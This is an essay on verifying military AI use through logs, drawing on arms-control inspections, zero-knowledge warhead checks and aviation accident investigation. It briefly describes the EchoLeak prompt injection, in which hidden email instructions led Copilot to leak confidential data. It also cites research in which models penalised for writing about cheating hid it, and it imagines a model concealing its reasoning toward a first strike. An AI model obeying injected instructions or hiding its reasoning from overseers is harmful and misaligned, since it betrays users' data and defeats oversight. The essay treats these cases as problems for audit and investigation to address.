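The lawyers who read the FBI's search logs learn whom the FBI is investigating. A military log reveals more, so defence officials can object that an outsider who verifies how they use AI will also learn what they are doing, which could endanger operations. A government can partly address this objection by giving a few reviewers security clearances, but a vendor, an ally or a rival state will rarely get that kind of access.

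Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, acknowledge the criticism that openness can reveal weaknesses for an adversary to exploit. Arms control negotiators have dealt with this objection for decades, and treaties have addressed it by letting inspectors answer a narrow question while learning little else.

### Negotiating what an inspector sees

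The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member country demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another, including a military base. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out rules for "managed access", under which the host has to let the inspectors in but may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host can remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict the analysis of samples to whether particular chemicals are present. The two sides can also agree that inspectors will enter only a certain number of buildings, which the inspectors choose at random.

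A host that withholds something must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that the hidden object or room has nothing to do with the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable, and they may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

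A reviewer could read the headquarters' log on similar terms. The headquarters could black out place names, and the reviewer could choose which sessions to read. If the headquarters withheld the photograph of site 5, it would have to give the reviewer other evidence of the photograph's age, such as the archive's record.

The convention's timetable would not work for logs. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. Meanwhile, the inspectors can watch the exits and check departing vehicles. This helps with a stock of chemicals, which has to be moved by truck, but it would not stop a headquarters from deleting the record of a session in a second. An outside witness therefore has to hold the log's hashes before anyone announces a visit.

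Challenge inspections also depend on one government being willing to accuse another. As of 2020, no country had ever requested one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) considers using the procedure after a gas attack that killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma. Routine reviews of AI logs would avoid this problem because nobody would have to make an accusation first.

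### Counting warheads through a canister

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union planned to convert some bases for the banned SS-20 missile to house the SS-25, whose longer range put it outside the treaty. American negotiators worried that a sealed SS-25 canister could conceal an SS-20. But opening every canister would have let the Americans see much of the SS-25, a modern missile.

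The solution was to measure neutrons, particles that warheads emit and that pass through a canister's walls. An SS-20 had three warheads and an SS-25 had one, so their neutron patterns differed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure:

1. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured both types of missile at Soviet bases. Their Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark.
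2. At later inspections, the Americans measured each canister from the outside. The Soviets watched, and both sides recorded the data.
3. If a reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50 percent, the Soviets had to open the canister.
4. Even if every reading matched, the Americans could choose one canister at random and look inside.

By the end of May 1991, both countries had eliminated all the missiles they had declared under the treaty. Each had also used its full quota of 60 short-notice inspections.

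The treaty authorised American inspectors to use an X-ray scanner for railcars at the Votkinsk missile plant, but the two sides disagreed about how to run it and what to do with its data. In early 1990 Soviet officials raised concerns about the operating procedures and how the Americans stored the scanner's magnetic tapes, and in March they let missiles leave the plant unscanned. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US secretary of state protested, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and the scanner was working under new procedures by the end of the month. Before the first audit of an AI model, the customer and the reviewer should agree on how to run the audit equipment and handle its data.

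### Equipment that stays with the host

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It can't keep an inspector beside every store of uranium, so it leaves seals and cameras. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* describes an electronic seal that sends a pulse of light around a loop of optical fibre about eight times a second and records every opening. If someone breaks into the housing, the seal erases its cryptographic keys. The agency's newer cameras keep their sensitive parts in a sealed core, so outside technicians can replace other parts but can't alter the images.

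Sometimes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shares equipment with the country it is inspecting. This saves money and reduces inspectors' exposure to radiation, but a host that knows exactly how a sensor performs can defeat it more easily. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) sets out the agency's conditions. The host can't open the equipment unless the IAEA is present, and the agency approves and installs every software update. The equipment must authenticate its data before anyone could change them. The agency plans for an adversary who has a national government's resources and knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys.

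Hosts often ask why the agency doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel reply that trusting them would usually let them alter the data, and then nobody could rely on the agency's conclusions. The only valid answer is "I don't know" when someone asks whether anyone has ever tampered with poorly protected equipment.

Most customers will own the computers that hold their AI logs, so a reviewer needs conditions similar to those arms inspectors rely on. For example, the reviewer could put its own seal on the device that signs the log. The IAEA also avoids sharing its measurements until the host has made its declaration, because the host could otherwise adjust the declaration to exploit measurement errors. A reviewer should likewise get the customer's declaration of scope before revealing which sessions or outside counts the audit will check.

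### A device that shows only yes or no

The design of a warhead is far more secret than the number of warheads on a missile. An information barrier is a device that measures a warhead in detail, analyses the data internally and shows only a green or red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that the host needs to know that the device will not leak secrets (a check called certification), while the inspector needs to know that the lights reflect a real measurement (a check called authentication).

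These needs conflict. The host may insist on examining the device alone, which *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) warns is a prime opportunity to tamper with it. Hidden functions in the software could leak secrets to the inspector or approve fake warheads, according to *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017).

One answer is to make the device simple enough to check completely. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from about 500 ordinary electrical parts, with no software. Inspectors can X-ray or dismantle each part, which they can't usefully do with a chip containing millions of microscopic components. Only 15 of the parts carry the sensitive signal. The device displays neutron counts from a few agreed energy ranges. In tests, it distinguished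 enriched uranium plates, which stood in for a genuine warhead, from depleted ones. Kowitt and colleagues admit that someone could still substitute a part during manufacture or shipping, and they have not yet worked out a certification procedure.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to avoid collecting the secret data. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof to physical objects and illustrated the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. If they match, the bags almost certainly held the same number,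 but Bob can't work out that number because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

For warheads, their 2014 paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, replaces the marbles with neutrons. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, describe a version that uses detectors in which neutrons leave visible bubbles:

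1. The two sides agree on a reference warhead, such as one the inspector picks from a deployed missile. They also agree on the number of bubbles a detector should show if nothing blocks the neutron beam, say 1,000.
2. The host secretly preloads sets of detectors with a "negative" of the reference warhead. If enough neutrons would pass through one spot to make 400 bubbles, the host preloads 600 there.
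3. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the warhead under test.
4. The host exposes both to the beam, and each side monitors its strength.
5. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the warheads match, every detector shows about 1,000, and the image is blank except for random noise.

A host with a fake warhead could prepare a negative to match it, but the inspector has a 50 percent chance of putting that negative behind the real warhead, where the mismatch would show. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five.

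With more warheads, one round can be enough to deter cheating. Suppose there are ten warheads, of which only the reference is real, and the test wrongly passes a mismatch 10 percent of the time. The only honest negative has a 1 in 10 chance of ending up behind the real warhead. The host therefore has a 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 percent, chance of escaping detection.

Philippe and colleagues tested the method on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. The matching arrangement produced a blank image, and three of the four fakes stood out clearly. The fourth, in which one aluminium cube replaced a steel one, was borderline and would have needed more testing.

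Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, pointed out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that the method shows only that objects are alike. Without a reference warhead the inspector trusts, the objects could all be empty containers. A failed test also reveals part of the secret negative. Even in tests that pass, tiny alignment errors could add up over many measurements and expose the design. But the researchers thought the inspector's last-minute choice would be valuable with any kind of detector.

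### Activity that nobody declared

These methods can only check objects that the host presents. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material and reported no diversion. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in undeclared buildings at the complex they had been visiting. In 1997 the agency's members approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, including some that a country has not declared.

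Inspection rights can also expire. According to Ryan (2017), those under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, and American officials later accused Russia of having violated the treaty since at least 2014.

Iran has used the secrecy objection to resist normal inspections. In February 2026, according to the IAEA (2026), Iran told the agency that they would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". The objection had some basis, because American and Israeli forces had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The agency stopped its verification work in Iran after 28 February, the Institute for Science and International Security (2026) reports. By June 2026 the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog says it has been unable to inspect Iranian facilities* (2026).

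A defence department could make the same argument in wartime, but if it kept its logs, the reviewer could examine them later. The IAEA has no such record of what happened to Iran's uranium.

### A yes-or-no audit of AI logs

An information barrier for a log could be a program. Suppose an allied government wants to know whether the headquarters followed two rules in March: a major or higher approved every strike, and the no-strike list was never more than a day old. The ally has no right to see the targets. An audit could work like this:

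1. The headquarters declares which systems and dates the log covers.
2. The headquarters and the reviewer install a program that both have examined.
3. Inside the classified network, the program checks that the log matches the hash that a witness already holds. It then checks the officer's rank and the list's date in every session.
4. It writes a short message with the question, the dates, the hashes of the log and the program, and "yes" or "no".
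5. A sealed device signs the message, and an officer reads it before it leaves the network.

This is a sketch of a system that does not exist. Fujimoto and Benz call for related "privacy-preserving agreements" on which parts of a military AI system, including its logs, inspectors may examine.

If the headquarters wrote the program alone, it could make the program always answer "yes". If the ally wrote it, the program might secretly leak targets. The reviewer could write it and give the headquarters the source code, or each side could write its own version, and the answers would have to match. The code should be short and plain. *Differential fuzz testing* cites recommendations to use the programming language C instead of the more complex C++, and to apply formal methods, mathematical techniques for checking what a program does.

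A program that compares ranks and dates might take a few hundred lines, which both sides could read in full. A language model that assessed whether officers had used "appropriate judgment" would contain billions of numbers that nobody can read, so it would be as hard to trust as the digital chips that Kowitt and colleagues avoided. Yes-or-no audits therefore suit rules about recorded facts, while people still have to review officers' judgment.

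The headquarters would check the program and the signing device for leaks, and the reviewer would check that neither has been rigged. The headquarters could supply ten identical devices, and the reviewer would choose one at random to use and take the rest away to dismantle. Attestation could confirm that the program that ran was the approved one. Both sides should also test the program on invented logs with planted violations, to check that it returns "no". This is easier than testing a warhead detector, because an invented log contains no secrets that a failed test could reveal.

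A dishonest device could also hide a few bytes of secret data in the random number that some signing methods include. A method that allows only one valid signature for each message would prevent this.

### How much repeated questions reveal

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, but several answers together can reveal much more. Suppose the ally knows that the headquarters considered between 1 and 1,024 targets in March. It could ask whether the number was above 512, then keep halving the remaining range, and it would have the exact number after ten questions. Twenty freely chosen questions are enough to identify one item among a million.

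Overlapping questions can also reveal secrets. If the answer to "Did every command comply?" is "no", but changes to "yes" when the question leaves out one command, that command did not comply.

The two sides should therefore fix the questions and dates in advance and limit the number of answers. Five yes-or-no questions a month would give at most 60 bits a year, less than it takes to store eight letters of ordinary text. Fixing the questions in advance would also prevent the ally from following up an answer with a more pointed question.

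A strict yes-or-no question may not be very informative, because a single typing error can make the answer "no". Justice Department lawyers found 127 violations in 9,089 FBI searches. An auditor who asked whether every search complied would have been told "no", without learning whether the FBI had been careless or abusive. If the auditor had asked instead whether fewer than 2 percent of searches broke a rule, the answer would have been "yes", but an agency that knew this threshold could make 181 of 9,089 searches improperly and still pass. Glaser and colleagues describe the same weakness in warhead detectors, because a host that knows the thresholds also knows which kinds of cheating the detectors will miss.

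The best use of such an audit is probably to decide when someone needs to look more closely. If the audit returns "no", a cleared reviewer would read the relevant sessions under managed access. If it returns "yes", the reviewer should still open a few sessions at random, as the Americans could with the SS-25 canisters.

### Does AI have anything like a neutron signal?

Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, argue that these comparisons fail because AI has no physical signal for inspectors to measure. Help Net Security reported their argument in June 2026 in *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. They cite the INF Treaty's neutron measurements, which trained experts could check against an objective standard. No such measurement can show whether a model will cause harm. They point to simulations in which language models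 playing national leaders escalated conflicts, occasionally to nuclear strikes. They also imagine a nuclear command system whose logs show every safety procedure working while the model's hidden reasoning moves towards a first strike.

Much of this argument is about predicting what a model will do, but an audit of past use doesn't require such predictions. If the imagined system recommended a strike, the log could show the recommendation and who approved it, even if the model's stated reasons were false.

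But part of the argument does apply to logs. A log entry exists only if the customer's software writes it, unlike the neutrons that a warhead emits whether or not its owner wants it to.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips. A single headquarters running a finished model could need only a handful of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that inspectors can visit data centres using existing methods, but that the visits take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

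Inspectors may find it easier to confirm that something is absent. In the *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023), a field exercise by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, inspectors practised confirming that items at a storage site were not nuclear. An inspector could similarly check that a room the customer had declared free of AI computers had none, without reading any prompts.

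The neutron signal was also less useful on its own than the argument implies. It was useful because the two governments had agreed on a benchmark, a margin of error and the right to open a canister. A customer and a reviewer can agree on similar procedures for declared AI systems. For undeclared systems, Fujimoto and Benz's other comparison, with the Biological Weapons Convention, may fit better. That treaty still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, partly because so many laboratories do research with both peaceful and military uses.

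Under the INF Treaty, each side accepted inspectors partly because it could send its own. A defence department that admits a reviewer gets no such right in return, so a legislature would probably have to require the department to admit one.

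## Recorders and investigators: aviation accidents

Surveillance reviewers and arms inspectors look for violations, usually when nobody knows of anything wrong, and often find none. Accident investigators start after people have been hurt and work backwards from the harm to its causes. Some of those causes are not violations, since a crew can follow every procedure and still crash because a procedure was bad.

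An auditor can sample a log, but an investigator needs the full record of one particular session, often months later. Aviation has collected this kind of evidence for about seventy years.

### What the recorders capture

A large airliner carries two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed, heading and the position of the controls, which show what the aircraft did. The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' speech, radio calls, alarms and background noise, which help explain what the crew was trying to do.

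The first American flight recorders, required on large airliners from 1958, scratched five measurements onto metal foil. Regulators expanded the requirements mostly after accidents that investigators had struggled to explain.

| Accident | What investigators lacked | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Comet jet airliners, 1954 | Any record of the last minutes | David Warren, an Australian scientist, proposed recording cockpit speech |
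| Mackay, Australia, 1960 | The same | Australia became the first country to require voice recorders |
| Two Boeing 737s, 1991 and 1994 | The position of the rudder | The US regulator required up to 88 parameters on new airliners |
| Air France 447, 2009 | The recorders, which lay on the Atlantic seabed for almost two years | Underwater beacons had to last 90 days instead of 30 |
| Alaska Airlines 1282, 2024 | Cockpit sound, which the recorder had overwritten | Congress required 25 hours of sound instead of two |

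The recorders on the two 737s stored five and thirteen parameters, but neither included the rudder. Without that data, investigators needed more than four years to conclude that the second aircraft's rudder had most likely moved in the opposite direction to the pilots' command. The American list now has 91 parameters, and the data recorder must keep at least the last 25 hours.

In the Alaska Airlines case, a panel blew out of the aircraft over Oregon and the crew landed safely. Nobody stopped the voice recorder afterwards, and it recorded over the event. An AI log with a short retention period could lose the record of an event in the same way.

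### Why the recorder survives, and when it stops

A flight recorder's memory sits in an armoured case, usually near the tail, which tends to hit the ground last. Manufacturers test the case with a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100°C, and the water pressure at 6,000 metres. A headquarters could protect its AI log similarly and more cheaply by sending a copy to another site.

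American rules require the cockpit voice recorder to run from the checklist before engine start to the last checklist after landing, and the crew has no ordinary switch to turn it off. Pilots can erase the recording only on the ground with the parking brake set.

An aircraft needs circuit breakers in case of an electrical fire, but they can also be used to cut power to a recorder. On SilkAir Flight 185, which crashed in Indonesia in 1997, the two recorders stopped several minutes apart, before the final dive. American investigators thought somebody had probably pulled the breakers, while the Indonesian inquiry could not determine the cause of the crash. Recorders can also stop without anyone interfering. Both recorders on a Jeju Air 737 stopped about four minutes before it crashed in South Korea in December 2024, apparently because the aircraft had lost electrical power.

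Even the best-protected recorder can stop, but the time it stopped is evidence. An AI log should likewise record every time someone switches off logging, including who did it and why, and immediately send that entry off the machine.

### Who opens the recorder

Under Annex 13, an international agreement, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. The countries of the airline and the manufacturer can send representatives. Annex 13 calls for a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year.

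In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. It began inside the Department of Transportation, but Congress made it fully independent in a 1974 law because it often has to criticise the department's aviation regulator. The board publishes its findings and recommendations, and the regulator has to respond to them, but the board can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft.

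The NTSB invites the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union to join an investigation as "parties". They send engineers and pilots, but not lawyers or insurers, to help collect and interpret the facts, and they can submit their own view of the cause. The board's staff writes the analysis without the parties, and the board members vote on it.

This arrangement would suit AI well. Anthropic's engineers could help explain why Claude ranked one site above another without having a say in whether the ranking, the old photograph or the officer caused the strike. A party might steer the investigators towards somebody else's mistake, but including several parties with opposing interests reduces that risk. An AI investigation should therefore include the integrator and the customer as well as the vendor.

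The NTSB's members have weaker protection against dismissal. The president nominates the five members and the Senate confirms them. By law, the president can remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. President Trump nevertheless dismissed the vice chair in May 2025, well before the end of the term.

### Limits on blame

Annex 13 gives investigations one purpose, which is to prevent accidents and not to apportion blame. American law backs this up with several specific limits:

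- The NTSB may publish a transcript of the relevant cockpit conversation but not the recording.
- The regulator may not use the voice recording to penalise the pilots.
- Nobody may use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though the underlying facts can come out in other ways.

The protection has exceptions. A court can let the two sides in a lawsuit hear a recording under strict conditions, and the FBI leads the investigation if a crash looks like a deliberate crime. The rules differ in other countries. In 2015 a Scottish court ordered Britain's air accident investigators to give prosecutors the recorder from a helicopter crash that killed four people.

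### Two investigations of one military crash

When a US Air Force aircraft crashes, the service usually runs two investigations, the first by a safety board. The board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the Air Force may use their statements only to prevent further accidents, not to discipline anyone. The statements and the board's analysis are privileged, so the service can withhold them from courts and the public. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that the Freedom of Information Act did not oblige the Air Force to release such statements.

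A second board, with a legal adviser, then prepares a report for the public and the families. It receives the factual evidence, such as recorder data and photographs of the wreckage, but not the confidential statements, so it has to interview the witnesses again. This time they know others may use their answers against them.

The public therefore reads the conclusions of investigators who may have heard less candid accounts. After an F-22 fighter crashed in Alaska in 2010 and killed its pilot, the public report blamed him for reacting too slowly to a loss of oxygen. The Defense Department's inspector general reviewed the report and found in 2013 that its evidence did not adequately support that conclusion. Outsiders could not compare the public report with the safety board's analysis, which was privileged.

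Neither board usually investigates a strike that hits the wrong building, because the aircraft worked. Instead, a commander appoints an officer to investigate. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The military found that the crew had taken off without the information on protected sites and that the aircraft's communications had then partly failed. A minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to its headquarters. Staff there had the list of protected sites but did not notice that the coordinates matched one of them.

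The military published a redacted report within seven months. It answered the main questions about the sequence of events, largely because the aircraft and the headquarters had kept recordings and messages. The charity still asked for an independent inquiry because the military had investigated itself.

### Candour and accountability

Supporters of privilege argue that witnesses who fear punishment will stay silent, and that the same cause will then kill another crew. The best evidence for this comes from an American scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots distrusted it when the regulator ran it, so NASA, which can't punish them, took it over in 1976. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation usually escapes a penalty, and NASA now receives about 100,000 reports a year. Judging by that total, people seem to report more to a body that can't punish them, though nobody knows how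 many reports would arrive without the protection.

The argument is weaker for military AI. Pilots usually share the danger with their passengers, so they have a strong personal interest in finding the cause. An officer who approves a strike from a headquarters is in no such danger. The people harmed are outside the organisation and may be on the other side of a war. If the strike was a war crime, international law may also require prosecution, and privilege that covered the whole investigation would protect the people who should be prosecuted.

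A reasonable compromise is to protect interviews but not logs, because a frightened officer may withhold an explanation, while the computer keeps the same record either way. Officers might move frank discussions off the system, which would be a real loss, but the prompts and the approval would still have to go through it. The protection for interviews should end where there is evidence of deliberate wrongdoing, as it does in aviation when the FBI takes over.

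A similar problem affects the model's written reasoning, which investigators would like to read. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites research which found that penalising models for writing about cheating can lead them to hide it. A vendor that wants the reasoning to be useful after an accident should therefore avoid training the model to make its reasoning look good.

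### A black box for AI

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store what its sensors detected and relevant information about its internal state. They argued that without one, investigators could not find out why a robot had caused an accident, and nobody could properly hold its makers or users responsible.

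Their proposal fits a care robot or a driverless car, which has sensors and a body. A language model has neither, so later researchers had to work out what to record in place of physical readings such as rudder position. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed logging an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators could trace a harm to its source. It also noted that combining several agents' logs could show how a fault spread from one to another.

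Ezell and colleagues start with three kinds of causes that an investigator might need to tell apart. "System factors" come from how people built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. "Contextual factors" come from the particular task, tools and information. "Cognitive errors" are the agent's visible failures to notice, interpret, decide or act correctly, though the term does not imply that the agent has a mind.

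In the hypothetical strike on site 5, the old photograph and the failed no-strike check were contextual factors. An instruction to rank sites by military value, with no penalty for outdated evidence, would be a system factor. The "high confidence" in the answer would be a cognitive error. Each has a different remedy and a different party responsible for it.

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for private evidence with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Public documents show that the filters let the instructions through, but not whether the model mistook them for the user's request or recognised that they weren't and complied anyway. Investigators would need the logs, the model's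 reasoning and the history of changes to Copilot's defences to find out.

Beyond the ordinary log, recent work asks for several things that matter mainly after an accident:

- **The same model, in working order.** Ezell and colleagues want investigators to be able to rerun an incident on the same version and in the same environment. A customer that replaces its model every few months should therefore keep the retired files, as aviation investigators keep wreckage.
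- **The state of each tool before, during and after use.** For the headquarters, this would include what the no-strike database contained at the moment of the check.
- **The agent's memory.** *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends saving a version number or, if the agent can rewrite its own memory, the full text. Manipulated material may exist only briefly and be gone by the time anyone investigates.
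- **How much freedom the agent actually had.** The same paper calls this "effective autonomy", and it can differ from what a manual allows. One user may approve every step while another lets the agent run all night.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* lists collecting all this efficiently and detecting security incidents automatically as open research problems. Detection is the biggest difference from aviation, because an airliner crash is obvious, while a benefits office may never learn that its model caused a wrong refusal. Existing public databases of AI incidents don't solve these problems. Ezell and colleagues note that they rely on news articles and voluntary reports, which rarely contain logs.

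A government would therefore need a list of events that automatically start an investigation, such as a civilian death, a wrongful arrest or a credible complaint that a model was involved. The list should also include near misses. In a statement of research priorities from more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, investigators may often find a familiar cause, and it will be more useful to learn why nobody had dealt with it.

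### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at home, in front of his family, for stealing watches from a shop in 2018. He had not stolen them. Michigan's state police had run a blurry image from the shop's camera through face recognition software, which returned his expired driving licence photo as a possible match. According to his lawyers, the photo was only the ninth candidate on the list.

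The printed result carried a warning that it was a lead and not grounds for arrest. A detective then put the photo in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. The contractor picked Williams, and a magistrate approved a warrant. Police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

Most of these facts became public because Williams sued. Detroit settled in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone solely on a face recognition result, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. It also agreed to review cases back to 2017. The software made the first mistake, but the records showed that the line-up had added no independent evidence, which an investigation limited to the software's accuracy would have missed.

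### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the dead at 175 or more and reported in March that a military inquiry had attributed the strike to an American "targeting error". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a press report from the same day that said the inquiry had preliminarily found that an American Tomahawk missile hit the school and that the targeting data were out of date.

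These findings were preliminary, and American officials have since given conflicting accounts. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander for the region, told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. In late June, President Trump said he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think the United States was responsible, according to the Associated Press story *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (95.5 WSB, 2026). An unnamed official told the news agency that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit.

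In a report on 17 September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States carried out the strike, and that it had not done everything feasible to verify that the target was military. Lotz reports that American officials did not reply to the mission's requests for information and meetings. The mission therefore reached its conclusion about verification without the records that would best show what anyone had checked.

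The official findings made public so far do not establish what part AI played, if any. Fox News (2026) reported that the military had confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and had said that humans made the final decisions, but this describes the war in general. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw the strike as showing a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, but this is an outsider's opinion, not evidence of how the target was chosen.

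| Question | Detroit arrest | Minab strike, from public information up to mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did an AI system contribute? | Yes, face recognition software | Not officially established |
| Was the information out of date? | The photo came from an expired licence | Reportedly yes, but not which data or how old |
| What checks did people make? | A line-up with someone who had seen only the video | Inadequate ones, according to the UN mission; no details |
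| Who approved the action? | A magistrate signed the warrant | Not public |
| Why did the software suggest this person or place? | A ranking alone can't explain this | Unknown whether any software did |
| What was the full harm? | One man held for about 30 hours | Number of missiles and full list of the dead still unknown in July |

Complete logs from every targeting system could help establish whether an AI tool was involved in selecting the school. Either answer would help the units still using the same data.

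The investigators may already have the answer. The Pentagon delayed a review of the intelligence behind the Iran school strike, according to a CNN report relayed by The Jerusalem Post in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The same article reports that the military began a separate investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections (*Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026).

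Under aviation's timetable, a preliminary factual report would have been due by the end of March. It could have covered whose missile it was, how old the targeting data were and whether any AI system had handled them, without having to name anyone, settle the cause or reveal the department's sources and methods. Armed forces have no such deadline for reporting on strikes on civilians, so the organisation under investigation also decides when the public learns the result.
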